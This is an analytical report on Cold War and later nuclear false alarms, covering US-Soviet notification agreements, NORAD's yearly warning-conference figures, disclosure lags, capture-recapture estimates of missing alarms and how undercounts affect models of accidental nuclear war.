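The 1971 agreement comes closest to requiring the two countries to report false alarms. Each must notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with the system or its communications. This duty applies only when the event could create a risk of nuclear war between them. Each side must also report an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and must give advance notice of missile launches that will leave its territory toward the other.

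These terms do not easily cover test data on a screen or a failed chip. Neither involves an object to report, and "interference" most naturally means something acting on the system from outside. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, a government may inform the other side but does not have to. Washington could therefore have argued that it did not have to notify Moscow of the November 1979 alarm, the subject of Brezhnev's message.

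The condition about risk gives governments another way to avoid reporting a false alarm, because the country that had the alarm judges how dangerous it was. A government that plays down its own false alarms, as Brown advised Carter to do in June 1980, will rarely decide that it has to report one. Proposals for exchanging notices of AI incidents would have the same weakness if they used a similar test.

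The 1995 alarm is harder for Moscow to explain. Russian radars had detected a real object that their crews could not identify. If Yeltsin did open the nuclear briefcase because of it, his government could hardly claim that there had been no risk, and it should have told Washington at once. It apparently did not. When the Interfax story appeared that afternoon, President Clinton's spokesmen said they were looking into it, and the White House later called it "totally unsubstantiated". Either Russia ignored the agreement, or its officers never considered the rocket dangerous enough to report. The second explanation would fit Podvig's account better than Yeltsin's.

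The 1976 protocol concerned how to send these urgent notices. The two countries signed it in September 1976, and it took effect in March 1977. The National Security Archive believes it may have been entirely secret until the Carter Library released it in 2013. The Archive's announcement describes it as an update to a 1971 revision of the hotline agreement. But the protocol's full title, given in the Archive's listing for the Defense Department memorandum *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, links it to the agreement on accident measures. The two 1971 agreements are easy to confuse because the countries signed them on the same day.

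A copy of the protocol was attached to an American paper on the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow. The paper, which the National Security Archive has posted, explains that diplomatic channels would do when time was not critical, but that the hotline was the fastest connection between the two leaders in an emergency. The notices would be secret messages between governments, so even if both sides had reported every alarm, the public would not have learned of any until someone declassified the messages. Because the protocol was itself secret, outsiders did not know to ask for them.

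The 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. They exchange these notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communications offices that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. Such a notice might have prevented the March 1980 alarm over the Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands. But the agreement did not apply to the Black Brant, which was not a strategic missile and was not launched by Russia or the United States. It also does not require either country to report an alarm that occurs despite a notice.

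In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026. The 1971 and 1988 agreements are separate and did not end with it, and neither government is known to have withdrawn from them. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether both governments still send every notice on time.

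The joint data exchange centre would have gone further. In 1998 Yeltsin and Clinton agreed to share information from their early-warning systems, and in June 2000 the two countries signed a memorandum to set up the centre in Moscow. It had still not opened when Podvig reviewed the plan in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), and it never did. According to Forden, the proposed site was an old schoolhouse nearly an hour from central Moscow, and Russians familiar with the negotiations thought the centre had no military significance.

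Podvig wrote in 2005 that this kind of cooperation would probably have helped the two sides work out what had happened in 1995. But Forden reported that American defence officials admitted the centre would only have made it easier to pass on the launch notice. Even that might have been enough, because the failure in 1995 was that the notice did not reach the right people.

The centre would have been less useful for revealing false alarms. A satellite's false report of a launch, as in 1983, might have shown up when officers compared data. A fault later in the warning system, like NORAD's chip, would not have shown up, because the sensors had reported nothing. Podvig also warned that sharing data could cause misunderstandings if one side detected an attack that the other had not reported. In peacetime officers could easily sort this out, but in a crisis each side would have reason to suspect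 that the other was hiding a launch.

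## Official tallies of warning conferences

The closest thing to a count of false alarms is NORAD's yearly totals of the conference calls that duty officers held about missile warnings. Most of those calls had nothing to do with a false alarm. Neither the agreements between Washington and Moscow nor the inquiries in Congress produced a count.

The longest series of figures is in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Barbara Marsh, a Navy lieutenant, took them from a February 1984 letter from Air Force Space Command headquarters.

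| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

These totals agree with the Senate report of October 1980, in which Hart and Goldwater gave the same numbers for 1979. Their 1980 figures cover only the first six months, with 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. That leaves 1,656 and 80 for the rest of the year, which is plausible. The four threat assessment conferences they reported also match Marsh's two for 1979 and two for 1980. Both sets of numbers probably came from NORAD, so the match mainly shows that NORAD did not revise them between 1980 and 1984.

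### What the conferences were about

Most of the 17,796 routine conferences were ordinary work, and in 1983 officers held about nine a day. Hart and Goldwater wrote that these conferences dealt with "events other than threatening or ambiguous missile launches". All 3,703 that they knew of followed either a real signal that a sensor detected or a change to the sensors.

Rocket launches around the world probably account for many of the conferences. In January 1978 Carter's party visited the NMCC, the Pentagon's command post, and Brzezinski asked about the chances of a false warning. Odom (1978) pointed out in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* that the warning satellites recorded launches almost every day, including American ones, and were "not simply waiting for a Soviet launch". According to Marsh, NORAD's officers evaluated even a test that intelligence had told them about in advance,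 and added every launch to the permanent record.

A routine conference about a Soviet test is therefore evidence that the warning system worked. A sensor detected a real rocket, the computers projected it would land in the ocean, and nobody thought the United States was under attack. The first column's total of nearly 18,000 is not a count of false alarms.

The 999 conferences on possible threats are more relevant, but they also include different kinds of events. Officers called them when a detection suggested there might be a threat to North America. Some must have been about outright false alarms, and others were probably about real missiles whose early tracks left the target uncertain for a minute or two. The yearly totals don't separate these cases.

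The columns may also overlap. A threat assessment conference normally followed a display conference, as it did on 3 June 1980, so the same alarm could be counted in both columns. NORAD's figures include no rule for counting such alarms, so it is safer not to add the columns together.

Placing the known alarms in the table shows how little it reveals about any one of them.

| Alarm | Highest conference | Likely place in NORAD's figures |
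|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | Threat assessment | One of the two for 1978 |
| About September 1979 | Probably display | Probably among the 78 possible threats |
| 3 October 1979 | Threat assessment | One of the two for 1979 |
| 9 November 1979 | Threat assessment | The other one for 1979 |
| 5 and 6 March 1980 | Display | Either display column for 1980 |
| 15 March 1980 | Threat assessment | One of the two for 1980 |
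| 28 May 1980 | None | Nowhere |
| 3 June 1980 | Threat assessment | The other one for 1980 |
| 6 June 1980 | Display | Probably among the 149 possible threats |

The alarm of 6 June 1980 sent bomber crews to start their engines, but in the tally it is indistinguishable from about 148 other conferences that year. The two test-data errors of March 1980 are hard to classify. In one, a radar computer treated a simulated target as real. This does not really fit Hart and Goldwater's description of the routine conferences, so NORAD may have counted it as a possible threat, or the senators' description may have been slightly too simple.

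Outsiders can match five of NORAD's six threat assessment conferences to known alarms. The sixth, one of two in 1978, still seems to have no public date or cause. Of the 999 conferences on possible threats, outsiders can match only a handful.

### Two definitions of a false alarm

In 1984 Linn Sennott, a mathematician at Illinois State University, and Brian Crissey used NORAD's figures to study launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles before the enemy's had landed. According to Marsh, they counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and used the totals to predict how often such alarms would occur. They built a computer simulation and a model from queuing theory, the mathematics of how jobs arrive and wait for attention. In their models, accidental war began if officers took so long to resolve an alarm that the country had to fire its missiles or lose them.

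Marsh objected that this was not what NORAD meant by a false alarm. The thesis adopts a definition based on NORAD's, in which a false alarm is a display that wrongly indicates missiles heading for territory the United States defends. The definition excludes routine displays that officers resolved by the usual procedures before anyone senior had to make a decision. Marsh counted six false alarms from 1978 to 1980, one for each threat assessment conference, and none afterwards. The count for 1983 is either 255 or zero, depending on the definition.

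Sennott and Crissey's number was certainly too high as a count of false alarms in the everyday sense. But it was reasonable for a queuing model, because officers had to resolve every possible threat, real or not, before time ran out. Their argument was weaker in assuming that a missed deadline would automatically lead to a launch. Marsh mainly criticized this group of studies for leaving out NORAD's actual decision process and the people in it.

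Marsh's own count has a different problem because the thesis later tightens its definition, requiring that officers called a threat assessment conference before anyone confirmed the threat. The alarms of 28 May and 6 June 1980 meet the original definition, since SAC's screens wrongly showed about 2,000 missiles on both days. They fail the stricter one because neither led to a threat assessment conference. An alarm could therefore be left out of the count because officers handled it well or at a lower level.

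Marsh explained that NORAD's commander had changed the way he called threat assessment conferences, which also affects the zeros for 1981 to 1983. By 1985, if a sensor site did not confirm a launch, he would probably stop the process and look for a fault in NORAD's own equipment. Under that practice, the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980 might never have led to a threat assessment conference, since the sensors had detected nothing in either case. The zeros are good evidence that fewer alarms went up to senior officers after 1980, but much weaker evidence that the equipment had stopped producing false warnings.

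Marsh treated the conferences as comparable anyway in the thesis, and wrote that in all six cases the sensor site had seen "absolutely no indication of a launch". That cannot be right for 3 October 1979, when a radar reported a track with high confidence, or for 15 March 1980, when the Soviet missiles were real. The numbers the thesis reproduces are more reliable than its account of what caused the conferences.

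### Why the numbers rose

Conferences on possible threats increased every year, and by 1983 there were almost six times as many as in 1977. Marsh gave three reasons:

- The military had brought more sensitive sensors into service, and operators had to keep calibrating and testing them.
- The Soviet Union was testing more missiles.
- The Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for calling a display conference.

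All three are plausible, but Marsh did not give the number of Soviet tests or the date of the new criteria, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The change of criteria matters most to anyone reading the table as a trend. If officers began calling conferences about events they would have ignored before, the totals could have risen without any change in what the sensors detected.

According to the half-year figures in the Senate report, officers had already held more routine conferences by 30 June 1980 than in the whole of 1979, and they held fewer in the second half of 1980 than in the first. The increase must therefore have begun before the embarrassment of June 1980, which helps to rule out the explanation that officers called more conferences because that embarrassment had made them more cautious. The November 1979 alarm could have made them more cautious. The new Pave Paws radar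 on the west coast was also still being tested in March 1980, which fits Marsh's point about sensors.

However, routine conferences fell in 1978, 1981 and 1983, while conferences on possible threats rose in all three years. Calibrating new equipment would mostly have produced routine conferences, so the steady increase in conferences on possible threats was probably due more to Soviet launches, the new criteria, or officers becoming more willing to call an ambiguous detection a possible threat. The table does not rule out a real increase in false alarms as another cause.

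### Faults that nobody logged

The largest known omission from the tallies is equipment failures. Before June 1980 nobody kept records of computers or communications devices sending out false information, and the tally for later years has no column for them. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater's inquiry that such failures might happen two or three times a year.

The known cases suggest that the estimate was low, or that it covered only some kinds of failure. Between November 1979 and June 1980, false data from inside the warning system caused at least six alarms. Three involved test data, and the other three came from the same part of NORAD's communications equipment. Hart and Goldwater described the unrecorded incidents as "random failures", which would leave out a switch in the wrong position or a simulation on a live display. If the spokesmen meant only breakdowns, the estimate of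 two or three a year fits the evidence better but does not cover human mistakes.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig also points out that it is unclear who decided that an incident was a random failure, or how. The alarm of 28 May 1980 was apparently treated as one at first. NORAD investigated it, and Podvig suggests that NORAD may have investigated every such failure, though no released document confirms this. If it did, engineers' reports on some of the older faults could still exist even though nobody kept a log.

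The lack of records also limited what the White House could learn. In a January 1978 memorandum, Odom told Brzezinski that the Joint Chiefs' staff was researching the chances of a false warning and would answer shortly. He added that the military had "vast experience" of how reliable and sensitive the satellites were. Whatever the Joint Chiefs replied, they could not have given a proper count of faults in the computers and communications lines further along the chain, because no such count existed.

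Faults became easier to record after the June alarms. NORAD installed monitors that alerted its staff whenever an active warning message went out, and its crews got a display of what the other command posts were receiving. Hart and Goldwater's wording implies that record-keeping began around then. If so, somebody had figures on equipment faults for 1981 through 1983, but the table in Marsh's thesis does not include them.

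### The third call of 1978

The threat assessment column is the easiest to check, because these conferences were rare and brought in senior people who wrote things down. Two of its entries conflict with other official papers.

NORAD counted two threat assessment conferences in 1978, but Odom called the one on 21 June the third of that year. Either NORAD's total omits at least one conference, or Odom counted something that NORAD did not.

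There are several innocent explanations. Odom may have miscounted or included a call of another kind. Some of the calls may have been exercises. Odom's January memorandum mentions IVORY ITEM, apparently a series of command exercises, which had greatly improved how the system worked at the highest level. A practice call would have reached the White House just as a real one would, and NORAD would have had good reason to leave it out of its count. The Pentagon's command post convened these conferences, so its records may also have differed from NORAD's. Or NORAD may have reclassified a call when it reviewed its files.

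The problem would remain even if Odom had counted from the previous autumn, when the government's financial year began, because NORAD recorded no threat assessment conferences in 1977.

Deliberate concealment seems unlikely, since NORAD admitted to two conferences in 1978 and would have gained very little by hiding a third. An exercise or a difference in record-keeping is a more likely explanation. No public evidence settles the question, though the Pentagon command post's logs for the first half of 1978 probably would. Because the total for seven years is only six, a difference of one conference would noticeably change any rate calculated from it, including Marsh's.

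### Was there a conference on 6 June 1980?

The other conflict is easier to resolve. GAO counted the alarm as a threat assessment conference, while the White House memorandum written that day placed it at a lower level, and the other evidence is strongly against GAO's classification.

Podvig's timeline, based partly on the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, shows a display conference that opened two minutes after the first false display and closed two minutes later. Podvig concludes that GAO was apparently wrong. NORAD's total of two for 1980 also supports this, since the conferences of 15 March and 3 June account for both.

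GAO had probably assumed that the second June alarm reached the same level as the first, which had the same cause. The passage contains at least one other apparent error. It correctly links the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon to the alarm of 3 October 1979, but on the next page it also attributes the alarm of 15 March 1980 to that radar. GAO worked under time pressure, and the committee chairman had asked it not to seek official comments, so the Pentagon had no formal chance to correct the draft. GAO did discuss the matter with defence officials, and it had checked its data for consistency with the Senate and Air Force reports.

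Because of this error, GAO's count for 1980 is one conference too high, and NORAD's count for 1978 may be one too low. The totals in the two lower columns run into the hundreds and thousands, and there are no comparable papers to check them against.

### The end of the figures

Marsh's table ends in 1983. According to secondary accounts, NORAD stopped releasing figures in the mid-1980s, so it may also have released figures for 1984. No official statement announcing or explaining this seems to be public, and no official totals are known for the decades since.

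NORAD may never have published its counts of warning conferences as a regular series, so it may be misleading to say that it stopped. The figures for 1979 and early 1980 became public because two senators were investigating the June 1980 alarms. Those for 1977 to 1983 survive in an Air Force letter that a graduate student used. Officers seem to have given out the numbers when somebody asked, and the releases could have ended without a formal decision if people stopped asking or if one officer refused.

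The other obvious possibility is that the later figures were kept secret. By 1984 critics of launch on warning were using the totals, in a column that rose every year, to argue that accidental war was becoming more likely. That would have given the military a motive to withhold later figures. But the Naval Postgraduate School approved Marsh's thesis for unlimited public release in March 1985, so the older totals were evidently not considered secret then. If the Air Force classified the figures, it probably did so later or only for subsequent years.

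In February 1985, the Air & Space Forces Association published an Air Force officer's claim that NORAD's computers had passed an exhaustive test in November 1980 and had "performed flawlessly since". This may be true of the computers, but no outsider could confirm it because there was no public record of faults. The claim also seems to conflict with Bruce Blair's later account of warning failures after 1980, though both could be true if those failures happened in the sensors or the communications lines.

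That September, GAO (1985) told Congress that "several false warnings" had occurred four years earlier, which would be 1981. The date was almost certainly imprecise, and the testimony is not evidence of new alarms that year. GAO traced the warnings to a faulty chip and lax test procedures, which caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and NORAD reported no threat assessment conferences for 1981.

NORAD must have kept holding conferences, since other countries kept launching missiles. Its later totals, if it recorded them, are probably in military files. They might be easier to request than papers on a particular alarm, because a researcher could ask for the number of threat assessment conferences in 1987, for instance, without knowing whether or when any took place.

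## Estimating how many alarms are missing

Some false alarms became public within hours, while others stayed secret for about 35 years. The table gives the disclosure lag for each alarm with at least a rough date of first disclosure.

| Alarm | First public account | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 1995 (Russia) | News agency report | Same day |
| 9 November 1979 | Newspapers | Two days |
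| 3 June 1980 | Pentagon announcement | Two days |
| 6 June 1980 | Pentagon statements | Within two days |
| 15 March 1980 | Senate report | Seven months |
| 3 October 1979 | Senate report | One year |
| 26 September 1983 (Soviet Union) | A general's recollections and a newspaper article | About ten years |
| March 1979 (Soviet Union) | Russian military history | About 24 years |
| 13 January 1978 (Soviet Union) | Russian military history | About 25 years |
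| 28 October 1962 | Scott Sagan's book | Probably about 31 years |
| 28 May 1980 | Declassified memorandum | Almost 32 years |
| About September 1979 | Declassified memorandum | At least 34 years |
| 21 June 1978 | Declassified memorandum | At least 35 years |

Five of the American alarms became public within about a year, through the press or the Senate, and the rest took more than 30 years. The two test-data alarms of March 1980 may fall in between, but their release date is unclear. An American alarm that appeared in neither the newspapers nor the Senate's list therefore usually stayed secret for decades.

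With lags this long, some alarms are almost certainly still undisclosed. The table also understates how long disclosure takes, because it covers only alarms that have become public and leaves out the longest lags, which have not ended yet.

Secrecy does not necessarily lessen as records age. The National Security Archive fought for 12 years to obtain the 1990 report on Soviet fears of attack, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study for the London research institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues point out that American agencies compete with each other over secrecy and sometimes reclassify papers that were already open.

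### Why recent decades look safest

The alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed secret for 31 years and nine months. Any alarm since about March 1995 that was kept secret for that long would still be secret in December 2026. Almost the whole period since the Norwegian rocket falls after March 1995, so the small number of known military alarms in those years is weak evidence that alarms became rarer.

Earlier counts had the same problem. Someone counting at the end of 1980 would have found five American alarms from January 1979 to June 1980. The count is now nine, and it could rise again.

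Epidemiologists face a similar delay when doctors are slow to report cases of a disease. They estimate what share of cases is usually reported within a given time and scale up the latest figures to match. Five of the nine alarms, or 56 per cent, were public by October 1980, so two known alarms in some later period would suggest a total of three or four. But this works only if disclosure follows a steady pattern, and the Senate inquiry that revealed two of the five was a one-off. The method also fails for a period with no known alarms, because scaling up zero still gives zero.

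False alarms may have become less frequent. NORAD repaired the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms, and Russia has probably tested fewer missiles than the Soviet Union did. The public record does not show whether there have been fewer alarms or whether recent ones have not yet been disclosed.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists often estimate how many fish live in a lake using a method called capture–recapture. Suppose they catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find that 20 have marks. A quarter of the second catch was marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which gives an estimate of 400.

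The same reasoning works for two lists of events. The estimated total is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of events on both. A small overlap suggests that each list contains only a small part of the total.

There are two obvious lists of alarms for January 1979 to June 1980. The first contains the five that officials or newspapers had named publicly by October 1980, which were those of 3 October, 9 November, 15 March, 3 June and 6 June. The second, drawn from released files, contains those five and four more: the PARCS radar's track of a falling object, the test-data errors of 5 and 6 March, and the brief display of 28 May. The formula gives an estimated total of 5 × 9 ÷ 5 = 9 alarms, which implies that none is missing, since nine are already known.

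This result doesn't show how many alarms are missing. Every alarm on the public list also appears in the files, so the overlap must equal the length of the public list. The two fives cancel, and the estimate is simply the length of the longer list. Before the alarm of 28 May came to light, the same calculation would have given eight and implied that nothing was missing. If an archive released papers on three more alarms, the calculation would give 12, with the same false reassurance that the list was complete.

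Capture–recapture requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that an alarm's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. These lists are not independent, because researchers asked for files on alarms they had already read about, and the same commands supplied information to reporters, senators and the White House. Alarms that set off a large response were also more likely to appear on both lists. These effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

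A simple mistake can also raise the estimate. Odom and the senators gave different dates for the Kuril Islands alarm because of a time-zone difference. If a researcher counted it as two alarms, the overlap would fall to four and the estimate would rise to 11.25, which would suggest missing alarms only because the dates differed.

Dividing the files by who received them gives a slightly better test. Papers that reached the White House mention seven of the nine alarms, all except those of 5 and 6 March. The released papers that stayed within the military mention six: 9 November, the two in March, and the three in May and June. Four alarms appear in both sets, so the estimate is 7 × 6 ÷ 4 = 10.5, or one or two alarms still missing. This estimate is fragile, because finding one internal military paper about the Kuril launches would lower it to 9.8. The sets are also not really independent, because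 the White House learned of most alarms from the military.

No version of the method can account for an alarm that nobody recorded, because such an alarm adds nothing to either list or to their overlap. NORAD's guess to Hart and Goldwater of two or three equipment faults a year would mean three to five cases in these 18 months. The files already include three, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June, so up to two more may be missing, or more if the guess was too low.

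We can also make a rough estimate, by subtraction, of the false alarms that did reach a conference. Brown told Carter that there were about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, which duty officers in conference quickly dismissed. If all of these were among the 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979, about 18 to 28 conferences would remain for everything else, including false alarms. Some of those must have concerned other countries' rockets, but officers probably treated many Soviet tests as routine, which would leave more conferences for other causes. Outsiders know of three false alarms recorded in 1979, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from a handful to several dozen.

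### How an undercount changes estimates of risk

Some studies of accidental nuclear war base their estimates on the rate of false alarms, so missing alarms can lead them to underestimate the danger. Marsh's 1985 thesis, the source of NORAD's yearly conference totals, shows how large this effect can be.

Marsh assumed that the United States would launch its missiles only if satellites and radars both reported an attack, a policy the thesis calls launch under attack. An accidental war would then require two false alarms close together. The calculation has four steps:

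- Marsh counted six false alarms in six years, or one a year.
- An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and carrying out a launch order takes at least three. The second alarm must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first.
- A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that another alarm follows a given one within 27 minutes is about 27 ÷ 525,600, or 0.000051.
- At one alarm a year, two alarms would coincide about once in 19,467 years.

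The expected time between coinciding alarms varies inversely with the square of the alarm rate. If alarms were twice as frequent, that time would fall to a quarter, because there would be twice as many alarms and each would be twice as likely to have another close behind it.

| False alarms a year | Basis for the rate | Expected years between coinciding alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Six alarms in the seven years of NORAD's figures | About 26,500 |
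| 1 | Marsh's assumption | 19,467 |
| 2 | Six alarms in 1978–1980 | About 4,867 |
| 6 | Nine known alarms from January 1979 to June 1980 | About 541 |

Marsh wrote of six years, but the thesis's own table covers seven, and all six alarms happened in three of them. Marsh's data therefore give a rate of two a year for those three years, even without assuming an undercount. The last row overcounts, because it gives the alarm of 3 June the same weight as a six-second display and a test error that everyone recognised at once.

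For submarine-launched missiles, Marsh used a nine-minute window and got 58,400 years. Submarine attacks look safer in this calculation only because a shorter flight leaves less time for a second false alarm. The figure does not account for a president also having almost no time to think.

The model depends on several assumptions:

- Alarms arrive at random and at a constant average rate, so one alarm does not make another more likely.
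- False alarms on the radars are independent of false alarms on the satellites.
- Any two alarms count as a coincidence, even if both come from the same kind of sensor.
- Each alarm lasts long enough to overlap with the next.
- The two countries are at peace, and nobody is sabotaging the system.

Marsh acknowledged that counting any two alarms exaggerated the danger, since a real coincidence would need both kinds of sensor to report roughly the same launch and target. Most of the known alarms also ended within minutes. Marsh therefore presented 19,467 years as a minimum.

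The assumption of random timing errs the other way, because the known alarms came in clusters. The two test-data errors happened on consecutive days in March 1980, and one piece of equipment caused three alarms within ten days that May and June. A single fault can also look like more than one kind of attack. On 3 June, the same chip made SAC's display show submarine-launched missiles and later intercontinental missiles. The screens fed directly by the sensors stayed clear, but a fault that reached both sets of screens would make Marsh's figure of 19,467 years meaningless, so it is not a reliable forecast.

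Marsh also considered launch on warning, under which a president might act on one kind of sensor alone. A single persistent false alarm could then be enough to trigger a launch, and the minimum wait was one year. Doubling the alarm rate would halve that wait to six months. An undercount therefore distorts the estimate more when a mistaken launch requires two independent failures than when it requires one.

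In other models, a hidden alarm may make no difference. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes one that Barrett and others published in 2013. It multiplies the yearly rate of alarms by three probabilities: that a display conference leads to a threat assessment conference, that this leads to a missile attack conference, and that the president then decides to launch.

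Officers held 147 display conferences on possible threats from January 1979 to June 1980, and four of the alarms, or 2.7 per cent, went on to the second level, a threat assessment conference. If another 50 alarms that had stopped at the first level were discovered, the rate of alarms would rise, but the share reaching the second level would fall to 2 per cent. The estimated risk of war would not change, because the number reaching the second level would still be four. Discovering another threat assessment conference, such as the possible third one of 1978, would raise the estimate, so the seriousness of the missing alarms matters more than their number.

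Graves proposed a method that starts with a chosen list of incidents, models the time between them and then adds subjective probabilities that a repeat would lead to war. The prototype used only two incidents. Leaving an incident off the list makes the time between incidents look longer than it was. When a critic objected that the probabilities were rank speculation, Graves replied that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the risk as negligible. Leaving undisclosed alarms out of a model similarly treats their number as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

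### A parallel case: weapon accidents

Accidents involving American nuclear weapons show how much a public list and an internal count can differ. The Pentagon's official list has 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser reported that a study for Sandia, a laboratory that helped design the weapons, had found at least 1,200 weapons involved in "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968.

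The official list and the Sandia figure count different things, so the gap between them does not show that the Pentagon hid more than 97 per cent of its accidents. The list counts events, while the Sandia figure counts weapons, and one crash could involve several. The official definition also covered only serious outcomes, such as a fire or explosion in a weapon, radioactive contamination, or the loss of a bomb. Sandia's engineers wanted to know what stresses a weapon might have to survive, so they had reason to include lesser mishaps in handling and transport.

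Still, the comparison shows that a government can keep a detailed internal record of minor failures for decades while the public sees a short list of major ones. False alarms may differ, given NORAD's missing fault records. The ratio between the two accident counts also cannot be soundly applied to alarms.

### What the published lists contain

Several researchers have compiled lists of nuclear near misses, but none set out to count every false alarm. Lewis and colleagues chose 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in which they thought misjudgement had nearly led to nuclear use. They left out weapon accidents and the Berlin crisis of 1961, the latter because in their view deliberate moves by both sides had driven it. Only four of their cases, the famous alarms of 1979, June 1980, 1983 and 1995, involved a warning system that reported a non-existent attack.

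Lewis and colleagues wrote that their list might be comprehensive or "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg of events". The institute's later web article, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), has one case fewer. Totals like these reflect what the compilers thought worth including.

Compilers also disagree about what counts as a near miss. According to Baum and colleagues, Tertrais argues in *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017) that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. Someone who shared that view could accept that all the alarms happened and still count no near misses.

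Baum and colleagues compiled a larger dataset of 60 incidents, including the Second World War. They listed 15 of these under headings for false alarms. They called the dataset "likely not comprehensive" and expected it to be more complete for the United States than for other countries.

| Decade | American | Soviet or Russian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1970s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
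| 1980s | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1990s | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2000s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010s | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table is better evidence of where researchers have looked than of how often alarms occurred. It lists seven incidents in the 1960s, by far the most of any decade, and none in the 2000s. For all seven incidents of the 1960s, Baum and colleagues cite works published in 1993 or later, among them Sagan's book and Schlosser's, and researchers have not yet had as long to study the 2000s.

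One entry for the 1970s, the alarm of November 1979, is clearly too few. At least three other American alarms and two Soviet ones from that decade are now public. Some came out only after 2018, but the alarm of 3 October 1979 had been public for 38 years by then. It appears in the GAO report that Baum and colleagues cite for the Kuril Islands alarm.

Both incidents from the 2010s were harder to hide than an alarm seen only inside a military command post. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile warning to people across the state and took 38 minutes to correct it. In September 2013 Russian radar detected two missiles over the Mediterranean, and Israel quickly explained that it had launched them in a test.

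Baum and colleagues also use a broad definition. Their 15 false alarms include a telephone signal that a Western spy in Moscow was supposed to give before an attack, and a failed telephone switch that cut SAC off from the Greenland radar. Only about eight involved a system that falsely warned of a missile attack.

Comparing the two datasets doesn't help to estimate how many false alarms are missing from both. Six of Chatham House's 13 cases count as false alarms under Baum and colleagues' broader headings, and all six are among their 15. Capture–recapture gives a total of 6 × 15 ÷ 6 = 15, which again equals the longer list's count only because that list includes all the cases on the shorter one. Baum and colleagues used the Chatham House report as a source, so the overlap reflects copying and isn't evidence that their list is complete.

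Other compilers expect that their lists omit many alarms. Phillips wrote in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* that the examples were only a fraction of the false alarms reported on the American side. NORAD's command post logs for some days of the Cuban missile crisis were still classified at the time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, describes its timeline *Accidental Nuclear War* as probably very incomplete because it covers only events that the United States has declassified.

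### Countries with almost no known alarms

The published lists contain very little about nuclear-armed countries other than the United States and Russia. Chatham House's 13 cases include one British, one Israeli and two involving India and Pakistan, but all four were conflicts that might have escalated rather than false alarms. None of the 13 involve France or China.

The one French entry in Baum and colleagues' list of 15 may not belong there. In 1966 a short circuit made a display show an order to launch, and a Mirage IV bomber took off with a live nuclear weapon. The error was a mistaken order, not a sensor's false report of incoming missiles. Their source is a French newspaper article from 2015, 49 years after the flight.

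The American figures may include British alarms. One of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System's three radar sites is at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, and its data went to NORAD. A false track there would probably have led to an American conference and been counted, if at all, in NORAD's totals.

For China, India and Pakistan, the lack of known false alarms may partly reflect a real absence of them. For much of their nuclear history, these countries had few warning satellites or large radars, and a country without either cannot have a false alarm of the kind NORAD had. China has been building such a network in recent years, so any early alarms would be recent, and recent alarms are the least likely to be disclosed. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine its government describing a nuclear false alarm.

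Lewis and colleagues warned against assuming that China and North Korea have had no incidents just because outsiders know of none. They also thought it unfair that governments such as those of the United States and Britain attract more scrutiny because they are more open. Ranking countries by known alarms would largely rank them by openness, and the most secretive countries would appear to be the safest.

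### Alarms counted twice or exaggerated

Combining lists can also count the same alarm more than once. The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 appears under 23 September in Phillips's list, 25 September in Chatham House's and 26 September in Baum and colleagues'. A Russian military history puts it in July. A computer program that matched entries by date could count this one alarm as four. The false signal from the spy in Moscow also appears under different dates, 22 November 1962 in Chatham House's list and 2 November in the other two.

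Merging entries too readily causes the opposite mistake. Baum and colleagues treat the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 as one incident because they had the same cause. They also list one false alarm caused by a satellite on 28 October 1962, but Phillips lists two. That morning, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile about to hit Florida. At 5.26 that afternoon, a new radar station at Laredo mistook a different pass of a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. These were almost certainly separate alarms, given how far apart the times and places are.

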